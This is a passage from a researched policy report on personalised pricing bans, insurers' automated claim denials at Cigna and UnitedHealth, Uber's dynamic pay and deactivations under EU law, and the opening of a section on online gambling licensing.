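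The ban does not apply to promotional offers, loyalty programmes, subscriptions, or price differences that reflect costs or local supply and demand. It also does not apply if the shopper consents to provide personal data in exchange for the price. Betting firms rely on the same kind of individual consent to use data, and it is much easier to obtain than the acceptance of shoppers in general. The promotional exclusion may be even wider, because a shop could raise its ordinary price to 8 and give most customers a personal discount to 6 or 4, with exactly the results in the last row of the table.

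New York's One Fair Price Act would replace the notice with a ban on personalised prices for most goods and services, starting 180 days after the governor signs it (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2025). It exempts insurance, lending terms that depend on creditworthiness, and prices that other laws require or authorise. The legislature passed the bill in June 2026, and the governor has until 31 December to decide, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). That summary also describes a modified disclosure duty for other pricing algorithms, but the printed bill contains none.

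The bill defines the ordinary price as one that the seller has openly offered to the public for a reasonable period, so the starting price cannot be wholly fictitious. It also limits the data that shops can use to set discounts. A shop may reward loyalty scheme members, people who identify themselves as part of a broad group such as veterans or pensioners, or customers with a certain purchase history there. It may not combine that history with data such as browsing or location, and it must offer each discount uniformly to everyone who meets the published conditions. A shop could still openly set an ordinary price of 8 and give discounts for past purchases that favour its more price-sensitive customers. Consumer Reports made a similar objection to New York City's version.

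Retailers argue that the rules go too far. The head of the Food Industry Alliance, which represents the state's grocers, said that members would stop offering loyalty programmes (WXXI News, *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*, 2026). The attorney general's office replied that most programmes could continue, and that shops could still send coupons for items a family often buys. Shops could not offer a discount to persuade a customer to buy something already in the cart. That seems a drawback of the bill, since some of those discounts would reach people who would otherwise go without.

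New York City's council passed a similar ban on 12 November 2026, and the mayor has indicated that he will sign it. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026), customers could also ask what personal data a business had considered in setting a price and how it had used them, even for a lawful discount. The law firm expects the ban to face free-speech challenges and notes that the text doesn't explain how to compensate a customer whose personalised price was lower than everyone else's.

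| Law | Who must comply | Penalties | Status on 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York State's notice | Most sellers, except insurers and many financial firms | Up to $1,000 per violation, after a warning letter | In force since November 2025 |
| Maryland's ban | Large food shops and grocery delivery services | Up to $10,000, or $25,000 for a repeat, after 45 days to correct the breach | In force since October 2026 |
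| One Fair Price Act | Most sellers, except insurers | Up to $5,000, then $20,000 for each later violation, plus restitution | Awaiting the governor |
| New York City's ban | Any business dealing with consumers in the city | Up to $1,000 for each customer or transaction | Awaiting the mayor, and due to start a year after he signs |

The One Fair Price Act would still allow surge pricing, because the bill excludes location data that a customer knowingly shares when the seller uses it to calculate a trip's cost or to assess local supply and demand. A Consumer Reports investigation published in June 2026 found significantly different prices on Uber and Lyft. The bill would cover those differences only if they came from other personal data.

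Connecticut enacted a ban on surveillance pricing on 4 June 2026, according to EPIC's *Connecticut Is Second State to Enact Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026). New Jersey enacted a law on 23 July that ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026) called one of the strongest in the country, and Seattle has banned surveillance pricing for groceries. Colorado's legislature passed a bill that also covered wages, but the governor vetoed it because it was too broad, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Midyear Personalized Pricing Roundup*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) counted over 100 state and federal bills on data-driven pricing in 2026. Lawmakers have proposed restrictions in Illinois, Florida, Virginia and several other states.

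Bills in Oklahoma and Tennessee would also forbid food shops to use electronic shelf labels, according to Inside Privacy's *State Lawmakers Introduce New Wave of Personalized Algorithmic Pricing Bills* (2026). New York's Assembly declined to vote on a similar measure, which trade unions supported because shops could use the labels to raise prices instantly and employ fewer people. A ban on labels would do little against personalised prices, since everyone in front of a shelf sees the same price, while personalised prices appear on shoppers' own phones, where nobody else sees them.

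Bans on personalised prices are hard to enforce. The Maryland attorney general's office estimated that enforcing the state's law would take a lawyer and a technologist, at about $325,000 a year, but the legislature's analysts did not assume that the office would need more staff. The groups that tested Instacart needed 437 volunteers to examine that one app, and still could not tell whether personal data had determined the prices. An attorney general who can demand a company's records could find out, but would first need a reason to suspect that company.

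## Health insurance claims: a doctor's sign-off on automated denials

A shop's software can set a personalised price without anyone approving it, whereas many American states require a company doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. The doctor has medical training and a licence to lose, but works for the insurer, which usually gains when it doesn't pay.

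### Why a denial pays

Insurers collect premiums in advance and keep what they don't spend on care or administration. The incentive to spend less is clearest in Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which 33 million mostly older Americans received their public health cover in 2024. Medicare pays these plans a fixed monthly sum for each member, however much care the member uses. Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* reports that federal inspectors found for-profit plans more likely than non-profit ones to refuse admission to a skilled nursing facility, where patients recover after a hospital stay. When an employer pays its staff's claims and the insurer only administers the plan, the employer keeps the money saved by a denial. The insurer gains less directly, presumably by having cheaper plans to sell.

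Refusing a claim also costs money. Traditionally, a nurse screens the claim and then a doctor, whom insurers call a medical director, reviews it. Former executives told ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, that this can cost a few hundred dollars. Suppose a claim is worth $300, and that processing a denial by hand or handling an appeal also costs $300. Paying 100 such claims costs the insurer $30,000. If it denies them all by hand and five patients appeal and win, it spends $30,000 on the denials and $3,000 on handling the appeals and paying those five claims, so paying all 100 is cheaper. If software picks the claims and a doctor signs the denials in bulk at almost no cost, the insurer spends only about $3,000 with the same five appeals.

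Insurers' software selects claims for denial in different ways. Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, compares the diagnosis and procedure on a claim with a list of combinations it accepts. naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, uses a program called nH Predict to forecast how much care a patient will need, based on the records of earlier patients. Either method could be right about most patients, and the doctor's task is to find the few it gets wrong.

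### Cigna's 1.2 seconds a claim

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, a business news service, reported that Cigna's doctors had refused over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022 using a list called PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. According to former employees, software flagged mismatches between procedures and diagnoses, and the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, according to internal documents, and one of them said that signing 50 took ten seconds. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PXDX cases they had handled, and one director had refused 121,000 claims in the two months.

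Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours, less than a third of one doctor's working time over two months. At five minutes each, the reviews would take 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for those two months. Cigna could probably have afforded that. In 2014 it estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would let it refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. If that figure is typical, 300,000 denials save about $40 million, while the five-minute reviews would cost $5 million, assuming a doctor's time costs $200 an hour. A doctor would have had time to look at each claim, and Cigna would still have had a strong reason to deny claims. The full traditional review, at a few hundred dollars a claim, would have cost more than the denials saved.

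Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving correctly coded claims, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It declined to answer detailed questions. It also said the reviews don't deny anyone care because they happen after treatment. That is true of the treatment under review, but a patient left with a bill may well refuse the next test.

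Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the list, confirmed that no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims. He defended the system, saying that it identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse and that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unneeded care. The average of 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that the doctors weren't exercising medical judgment, but it doesn't show that the denials were wrong. A good list could be right most of the time, and nobody has published a check of a random sample of the 300,000 denials.

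Two Cigna members sued the company in California in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, they alleged that Cigna had broken a state rule requiring a thorough, fair and objective review of each claim. Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them represent 3 million members.

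### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's insurance arm covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a case against UnitedHealth and naviHealth that began in November 2023. The plaintiffs allege that the companies used nH Predict, a program that forecasts the length of rehabilitation stays, in place of doctors to end patients' cover. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in a newsletter critical of insurers, describes internal documents that set a 2023 target for staff to keep stays within 1% of the forecast number of days, or about five hours on a 20-day stay. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. Even if it applied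 only to the average stay, it would have left them little room to extend care beyond the forecasts.

UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals, and they may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is medically necessary, one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, reviews the patient's clinical information and decides. A spokesperson told Becker's, a trade publication, that the program is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan.

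Letting non-doctors approve care but not refuse it is sensible, because it reserves doctors' time for the decisions that can hurt a patient. But both accounts could be partly true. The coordinators choose which cases to send to a doctor, so if their managers judge them against the program's forecast, the program influences which patients are considered for denial, even though a doctor signs every denial. The incentives naviHealth gave its coordinators matter as much as who signed.

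The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the coordinators' and medical directors' pay and performance reviews, the program's development goals, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors, and the work of the company's internal AI Review Board. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code.

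Only the contract claims against UnitedHealth survive, because federal Medicare law overrode several of the state-law claims. UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the question is whether the company kept that promise. An insurer that had never promised a human decision would be harder to sue in this way.

By late October 2026, the court had not answered that question or decided whether the plaintiffs may represent other members. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), issued on 1 September, let UnitedHealth add a "filed-rate" defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. This defence generally prevents courts from recalculating prices that a regulator has accepted. It matters because the plaintiffs want to recover part of their premiums, as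 they explained in their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

A US Senate subcommittee investigated UnitedHealth in 2024. According to the court's order, the subcommittee confirmed that the insurer's denial rate for post-acute care, the care that follows a hospital stay, more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the software nH Predict in 2019. The comparison has no control group and cannot separate the contractor's effect from the software's. Insurers could also suspend their approval requirements early in the pandemic, which may have lowered the rate at the start of the period.

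More recent figures from the inspector general of the US health department also suggest that the software is only part of the explanation. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reports that naviHealth refused 14% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024, compared with 11% where insurers handled requests themselves and 9% at other contractors. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* gives much higher naviHealth denial rates for other kinds of post-acute care, at 73% for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation. UnitedHealth has told the court in a sworn declaration that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for either. If so, naviHealth's highest denial rates have another cause, such as strict criteria or its clients' wish to save money, which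 banning the program would not remove.

### Few appeals, and most of them succeed

An appeal is a later review of a denial. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, has the latest full count. Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million requests in whole or in part, 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and the insurers reversed 80.7% of those appealed. The inspector general found that patients appealed 18% of refusals for nursing facilities in June 2024 and that 95% of those appeals succeeded. For naviHealth's denials, 97% of appeals succeeded.

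The UnitedHealth complaint alleges similar figures, with about 90% of denials reversed on appeal but only about 0.2% of patients appealing. The widely quoted claim that the program has a 90% error rate comes from this lawsuit. But the 90% covers only the denials that were appealed, which are not a random sample. On KFF's figures, 11.5% of denials were appealed and insurers reversed 80.7% of those, or about 9% of all denials. The share of all denials that were wrong depends almost entirely on what one assumes about the 88.5% that were never appealed.

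| Assumed share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Resulting share of all denials that were wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| 20% | 27% |
| 40% | 45% |
| 80.7%, as among the appealed ones | 81% |

The true figure is probably below 81%, because patients and doctors are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. But some people with strong cases are too ill or confused to appeal, and others cannot wait for a decision. Patients seeking a nursing place waited about six days, often in a hospital bed. KFF also points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later, so a reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was careless.

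Independent reviewers could re-examine a random sample of unappealed denials to find out how many were wrong. The reversal rate can still help to compare systems. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, refused 27.6% of the few requests it reviewed in advance in 2022, but only 28.7% of first-level appeals succeeded. Part of the gap with Medicare Advantage may arise because traditional Medicare reviews different services. Within Medicare Advantage, reversal rates in 2024 ranged from 51% at Kaiser, an insurer that generally runs its own hospitals, to 95.5% at Centene, according to KFF.

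Denial rates can also mislead. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of approval requests in 2024 and its competitor Elevance only 4.2%, but UnitedHealth required approval less often, with 1.0 request per member compared with Elevance's 3.0. Both therefore denied about 13 requests per 100 members.

### Laws that require a human decision

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The decision must consider the patient's clinical history, which a reviewer cannot do for 50 patients in ten seconds. Arizona has gone further since July 2026, requiring a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgment. Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes a growing body of state laws that press insurers to show that AI complements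 human judgment in these reviews.

Similar duties existed before the new laws. California already required a thorough, fair and objective investigation when Cigna's doctors were signing denials in batches, and Maryland required its insurers' doctors to be objective and flexible. A former Cigna official told ProPublica that executives thought PXDX might be in a legal grey area, but that the company's lawyers approved it. A regulator can't tell from a signed denial letter whether the doctor read the file, so enforcing the new laws will require inspectors to ask for records of the time doctors spent on claims.

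State laws also have little force over Medicare Advantage, which is governed by federal rules instead. Since 2024, plans may use prior authorisation (approval before treatment) only to confirm a diagnosis or check that care is medically necessary, and they may not apply stricter criteria than traditional Medicare. Under federal rules, AI should also not be the sole basis for a denial.

The denial rate rose from 6.4% in 2023 to 7.7% in 2024, the first year of the new criteria, according to KFF. Requests per member fell slightly, from 1.8 to 1.7, but denials per 100 members still rose from about 12 to 13. Denials might have risen more without the rule, but no comparison group exists to test that. For 2025, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that six large Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and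 reversed 67% of the denials that patients appealed. These figures leave out urgent requests and smaller insurers, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

The effect of California's SB 1120 is even harder to measure. Federal law now requires many insurers to publish their denial rates, but for individual private insurance the requirement covers only states that use the federal HealthCare.gov marketplace, and California runs its own. A good test would compare denials for the same services in California and in states without such a law, before and after SB 1120 took effect in January 2025.

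Public anger, which grew after a gunman killed the head of UnitedHealth's insurance business in 2024, may have done more than these laws to reduce the number of decisions that need approval. The Spokesman-Review's *UnitedHealth's $3 billion AI push has bots calling doctors* (2026) reports that UnitedHealth and its rivals have since been removing some approval requirements under pressure from Washington.

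Medicare has begun to use AI in its own reviews. Its WISeR pilot started on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to last six years. Technology companies review requests for services that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes for chronic wounds and implanted nerve stimulators. Licensed clinicians must make every decision not to pay. But the companies receive a share of the savings, which gives them much the same reason as an insurer to refuse requests.

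The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, alleges that WISeR's denial rates are inappropriately high. It sued in March 2026 to obtain records on the pilot's safeguards and performance. Prior authorisation can save Medicare money without AI. An earlier scheme for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips saved about $650 million over four years. WISeR should be easier to evaluate than the state laws because researchers can compare its six states with the rest of the country. They would need to measure patients' health as well as spending.

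### What a reviewer can add

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) gives a general reason to doubt such laws. It surveys 41 policies that call for human oversight. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong, and that the policies therefore give a false sense of security. This makes it easier to adopt faulty algorithms and lets agencies and vendors escape responsibility for the harm.

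Green proposed *institutional oversight* instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human review works. The public would then have a say in whether to approve it. Under this procedure, Medicare would have had to test, before WISeR launched in January 2026, whether its clinicians catch bad recommendations. With the program already running, the Electronic Frontier Foundation is suing for performance records.

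Newer experiments mostly support Green's objection about ability. The experts in EduPanel missed more than half of the planted errors. The professionals in the European Commission's experiments, who tended to favour the company over fairness, more closely resemble an insurer's doctor. However, none of these experiments had people review insurance claims, and Green wrote about governments, which don't normally profit from a refusal. At Cigna, the doctors spent about a second on each claim, so their ability was hardly tested.

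There are still good reasons to require a person. A named doctor who signs a denial can be questioned in court or lose a licence. A doctor can also recognise a case that a list of codes wasn't written to cover. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain in 2021, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a lack of vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay. He appealed, and another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no vitamin D deficiency before the test that established it. An outside doctor then read the file and found the test medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

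This is only one case, but it suggests that reading the file isn't enough if the reader works for the company that will have to pay. In Medicare Advantage, when a plan upholds its own denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care, the private plans that cover many poorer Americans, and the HealthCare.gov marketplace have no such automatic step. Plans reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025, compared with 47% and 43% in the other two markets. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review may lead plans to review their own denials more carefully, although the gap could also mean that Medicare Advantage plans wrongly deny more requests.

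## Ride-hailing drivers: the right to have a person review pay and dismissal

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber use software to set passengers' fares and drivers' pay, assign jobs and flag accounts that look fraudulent. Nobody could check every fare by hand, whereas an insurer's doctor can in principle read every claim before refusing it. European law restricts only the automated decisions that affect people most. How well it protects a driver depends largely on what the person reviewing the decision does.

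### Four decisions and their effect on profit

On each trip Uber keeps the difference between the passenger's fare and the driver's pay. In Britain it used to take a fixed share of the fare, first 20% and later 25%. At 25%, Uber kept £5 of a £20 fare and the driver got £15, and if Uber charged the passenger more, the driver's pay rose in proportion. Uber ended the fixed share when it introduced dynamic pricing, in London in February 2023 and across Britain by that summer. Fares and pay now vary separately, according to place, time, the probability that someone cancels, and factors Uber doesn't disclose. The software could charge £24 for the same trip and pay the driver £14, doubling Uber's earnings to £10.

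Job offers affect profit because Uber pays drivers while they travel to a passenger and carry one, but not while they wait between jobs. Having more drivers on the road therefore costs Uber very little and gets passengers a car sooner. It also makes it harder for a driver to refuse a badly paid trip, since another driver nearby will probably take it. Drivers can decline offers, but some suspect the software sends them fewer jobs when they do.

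Closing a driver's account, or *deactivation*, can stop fraud that costs Uber money. When a deactivation is mistaken, the driver loses an income, but Uber loses little as long as other drivers are waiting. Uber therefore has a much weaker reason to check flagged accounts carefully than Citigroup had to check its share orders.

### Pay before and after dynamic pricing

Uber's app doesn't show drivers what passengers pay, and Uber forbids drivers to ask. However, data protection law in Britain and the EU lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds on them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analyses the records that 258 British drivers obtained through Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. The records cover more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Drivers helped choose what to measure, including hourly pay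 that counts waiting time, as a British employment tribunal had said it should.

| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, without waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's surplus per hour of driving | £8.47 | £11.70 |

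The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after, adjusted for inflation but not for drivers' costs such as fuel. Hourly pay fell by 14% if waiting counts as work and by 3% if it doesn't. Dividing one measure by the other implies that paid driving fell from about 60% of drivers' logged-in time to 53%. Most of the fall in hourly pay therefore came from longer waits, which an influx of new drivers could explain just as well as the pricing software could.

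The surplus is what Uber keeps from fares after paying the driver, before its other costs. It rose by 38% although Uber's mean share stayed at 25%, which Binns and colleagues explain by Uber taking a larger share of more expensive trips. For example, if one passenger pays £10 and another pays £30, Uber keeps £10 in total at a flat 25%. If it takes 10% of the £10 fare and 40% of the £30 fare, the average of the two rates is still 25%, but Uber keeps £13.

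The 38% is less reliable evidence about dynamic pricing than the pay figures are. Its earlier period, January 2020 to February 2022, includes much of the pandemic and a year in which Uber's commission was still 20%. A change in Uber's records also left the researchers without usable fares for the year just before dynamic pricing.

When the press reported shares as high as 47%, Uber responded that these did not hold when averaged over a week, and that its share had been stable for many years. The steady mean supports Uber on this, but a driver who mostly gets trips on which Uber takes 35% does not benefit when Uber takes 10% on someone else's trips. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

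The drivers were volunteers from a population of about 100,000, and people with a grievance were probably more likely to take part. The study also had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in passenger demand or the number of drivers. It does show that drivers' experience became a poor guide to what a trip would pay. Statistical models trained on earlier years' trips mostly failed to predict pay in 2023. A model trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay well, so drivers may be able to learn the new pattern if Uber doesn't change it.

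### When a decision is "solely automated"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, generally forbids decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions, for example when the automated decision is necessary for a contract, but the company must then provide safeguards, including a way to contest the decision.

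The word "solely" could let a company avoid the rule by adding a person to the process. If a reviewer earns €30 an hour and spends one minute approving each deactivation, the review costs the company 50 cents a driver. To prevent such avoidance, European data protection authorities have issued guidance that the human involvement must be meaningful. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), the involvement can't be merely symbolic, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

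The same boundary can also determine whether a driver gets an explanation. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that this right applies only to decisions that are solely automated. Metikoš criticises this reading because software can be decisive even when a person formally decides. Austria's regulator took a broader view in 2020. Under the Dutch reading, a company that provides real review may be entitled to withhold the explanation a driver would need to judge the quality of that review.

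### Two reviewers at Uber

The Amsterdam court applied these rules on 4 April 2023 in three linked cases, which drivers brought with the help of a British union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU). Four drivers challenged Uber's closure of their accounts for alleged fraud, and two other groups sought data from Uber and its competitor Ola. In the first case, Uber argued that people had made the decisions. Its software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and then two employees in its risk team had to agree before the company closed an account, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a record of the original trial. Internal protocols told them to consider other facts besides the software's output.

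A lower court had accepted this defence, but the appeal court rejected it for three of the four drivers. The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber had not shown how its employees influenced the decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. The messages closing their accounts did not describe what they had supposedly done. The court concluded that the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted by the barrister Turner, 2023).

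The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made it plausible that a person had intervened. An interview is a sensible minimum, because a reviewer who sees only the software's evidence is unlikely to discover that it is wrong. But an interview doesn't show that the reviewer was willing to decide against the company. The share of flagged accounts that reviewers clear would be better evidence. Clearing 30% would show that they do overrule the software, though clearing none could mean either that the software is very accurate or that they approve every closure it suggests.

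The drivers mainly won information. Uber had to tell the three drivers which factors went into the decisions and roughly how much weight each carried, in enough detail for them to understand the reasons. The court also granted most of the requests in the other two cases. Those requests covered matters such as how Uber matches drivers with passengers and calculates fares, and the fraud probability score that Ola gave its drivers. Both companies argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, but the judges ruled that this could not justify withholding everything.

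In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had not fully complied, because it had told two of the drivers only about the human review and nothing about the automated part of the decision. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber owed the drivers €584,000, and the sum was growing by €4,000 a day. The judge suggested that Uber might be withholding information deliberately to protect its business model. The daily penalty comes to about €1.5 million a year, or roughly 0.003% of Uber's 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion. A firm that considered only money would pay rather than disclose the information if secrecy was worth more to it than the penalty.

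In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, €825 million, for using automated systems to deactivate drivers without adequately informing them (Reuters, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, 2026). The case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France, according to the trade publication Just Auto. The fine is about 1.9% of Uber's turnover, and the legal maximum is 4%. Uber has appealed, so the fine is not yet evidence that the rule has changed how the company treats drivers.

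### Could a person review pay as well?

Dutch courts may also have to decide whether Article 22 covers the software that sets pay and allocates jobs. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* summarises the foundation's collective claim for drivers in seven countries, which seeks to make Uber stop these automated decisions and compensate the drivers. The foundation's economic consultants estimate that 48% of the Dutch drivers in their data lost an average of €7,508 a year, and that 66.7% of the British drivers lost an average of £5,337. These estimates are preliminary and were made for one side of the lawsuit.

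Human review of each payment would be impractical. The 1.5 million trips in the Oxford study, which covered only 258 drivers, would take 25,000 hours to check at one minute per trip, or about 14 years of full-time work. A reviewer would also need a standard for what a trip should pay, which the old fixed commission supplied without any review. Review makes more sense for deactivations, which are rarer and depend on facts the driver can dispute. For pay, a limit on Uber's share or a minimum hourly rate would probably protect drivers better.

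### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers companies that organise work through apps, including food delivery and cleaning. It forbids them to leave dismissals to an algorithm. Drivers can also get an explanation of significant decisions and ask a person to review them. The staff who oversee the software must have the authority to override it, and the directive protects them from dismissal or other punishment for doing so. This gives staff less reason to fear intervening, but a company could still reward agreement with the software in less visible ways, such as through promotions.

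Under the directive, workers are also presumed to be employees if the platform directs and controls them, so the company has to prove otherwise. National law determines which facts count as control. Platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing automated systems, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026).

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia were the only four of the 27 to do so in time, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive, as 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reported.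 In late November, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. The European Commission can take late countries to court, and the court may fine them. In 2025, Germany had to pay €34 million for its delay over the whistle-blower directive.

Meeting the deadline doesn't guarantee strong protection. Estonia's draft from July 2026 left out the presumption of employment, and the ride-hailing company Bolt was pleased that its drivers would remain independent, according to dv.ee's *Платформы довольны* (2026). The ministry's adviser said the rule on dismissals requires a person to "take part" in the decision. Uber's two risk employees also took part, so Estonian courts may have to settle the same question as the Amsterdam judges. However, the minister promised that platforms would have to justify closing an account.

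It is too early to measure the directive's effects. Because some countries are late in applying it, researchers could compare how many deactivations companies reverse, and how quickly, in those countries and in the ones that have applied it.

### Bargaining over the algorithm

Each driver accepts the app's terms individually, and one told the Oxford researchers that drivers had agreed to dynamic pricing because they had no other option. If ten drivers are waiting and one refuses a trip for £6, the app can offer it to the other nine. Refusing works only if enough drivers do it together. Collective bargaining could let drivers negotiate the terms through representatives who can withhold agreement. The consultation that the directive requires is weaker, because a company can hear objections and go ahead anyway.

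Dutch unions have struggled even to start negotiations. The union FNV argued that Uber drivers work under Uber's authority and should be covered by the taxi industry's collective agreement. A lower court agreed that they were employees, but on 27 January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected employee status for drivers as a whole, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions. Some drivers had sided with Uber. In Britain the TUC, a federation of trade unions, argues that workers cannot meaningfully influence or challenge dynamic pay, individually or together. In ERR News' *How will the incoming platform work law affect workers' security?*, a researcher in Estonia said that platforms had lobbied hard over the new law while workers' representatives seemed absent.

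None of these cases includes a measurement of how bargaining affected pay. Organised drivers have been more successful at getting information, through the Amsterdam judgments and by pooling the records that made the Oxford study possible. In the United States, a similar project to collect drivers' data influenced a Colorado law that requires platforms to disclose the fare, distance and direction before a driver accepts a trip.

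Unions with bargaining power would probably do better to negotiate the pay formula than a right to have someone review individual payments. Payment for waiting time would be an especially useful demand, because it would give Uber a reason not to put more drivers on the road than it needs. Uber might respond by restricting when drivers can log in, and drivers would then lose some of the flexibility that attracts people to the work. A trial in one city could measure this trade-off by comparing drivers' access to work and their pay per hour, counting time spent waiting, with those in a similar city that kept the old terms.

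## Online gambling: operating under a licence

The fines Uber has faced over drivers' accounts are small relative to its turnover, and it has kept trading while it appeals. An online gambling firm in Britain faces a bigger threat, at least in principle, because it needs a licence from the Gambling Commission to take bets from British customers. The Commission, which regulates the industry, can fine the firm or suspend or revoke its licence. The licence also requires the firm to look for signs that gambling is harming a customer and then act to reduce the harm, which is demanding for a business that makes its money from customers' losses.

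### Where the money comes from

An operator's revenue, which the industry calls gross gambling yield, is what customers stake minus what they win back. Suppose a slot game keeps 4% of stakes on average and a customer makes 600 spins an hour. At £2 a spin, the customer stakes £1,200 an hour and loses £48 on average. At £20 a spin, the average loss is £480. A few customers who play for long hours at high stakes can therefore bring in more revenue than hundreds of occasional ones.

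In 2020 a House of Lords committee reported that 60% of the gambling industry's profits came from the 5% of customers who were problem gamblers or at risk of becoming so. That figure covers betting shops as well as websites, and the market has changed since. *Gambling Harm* (2026), the House of Lords Liaison Committee's follow-up to that work, examines the role of higher-spending customers again.

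Online slots brought in £788 million in the last quarter of 2025, with 4.6 million accounts active in an average month, according to PressGiochi's *Nel Q3 2025-2026, il GGY si è attestato a £1,5 miliardi* (2026), an Italian trade publication's account of the Commission's data. That is about £57 an account each month. One customer of QuinnBet, an online betting firm, earned about £2,000 a month and lost £9,000 in four days, about what 160 average slot accounts lose in a month.

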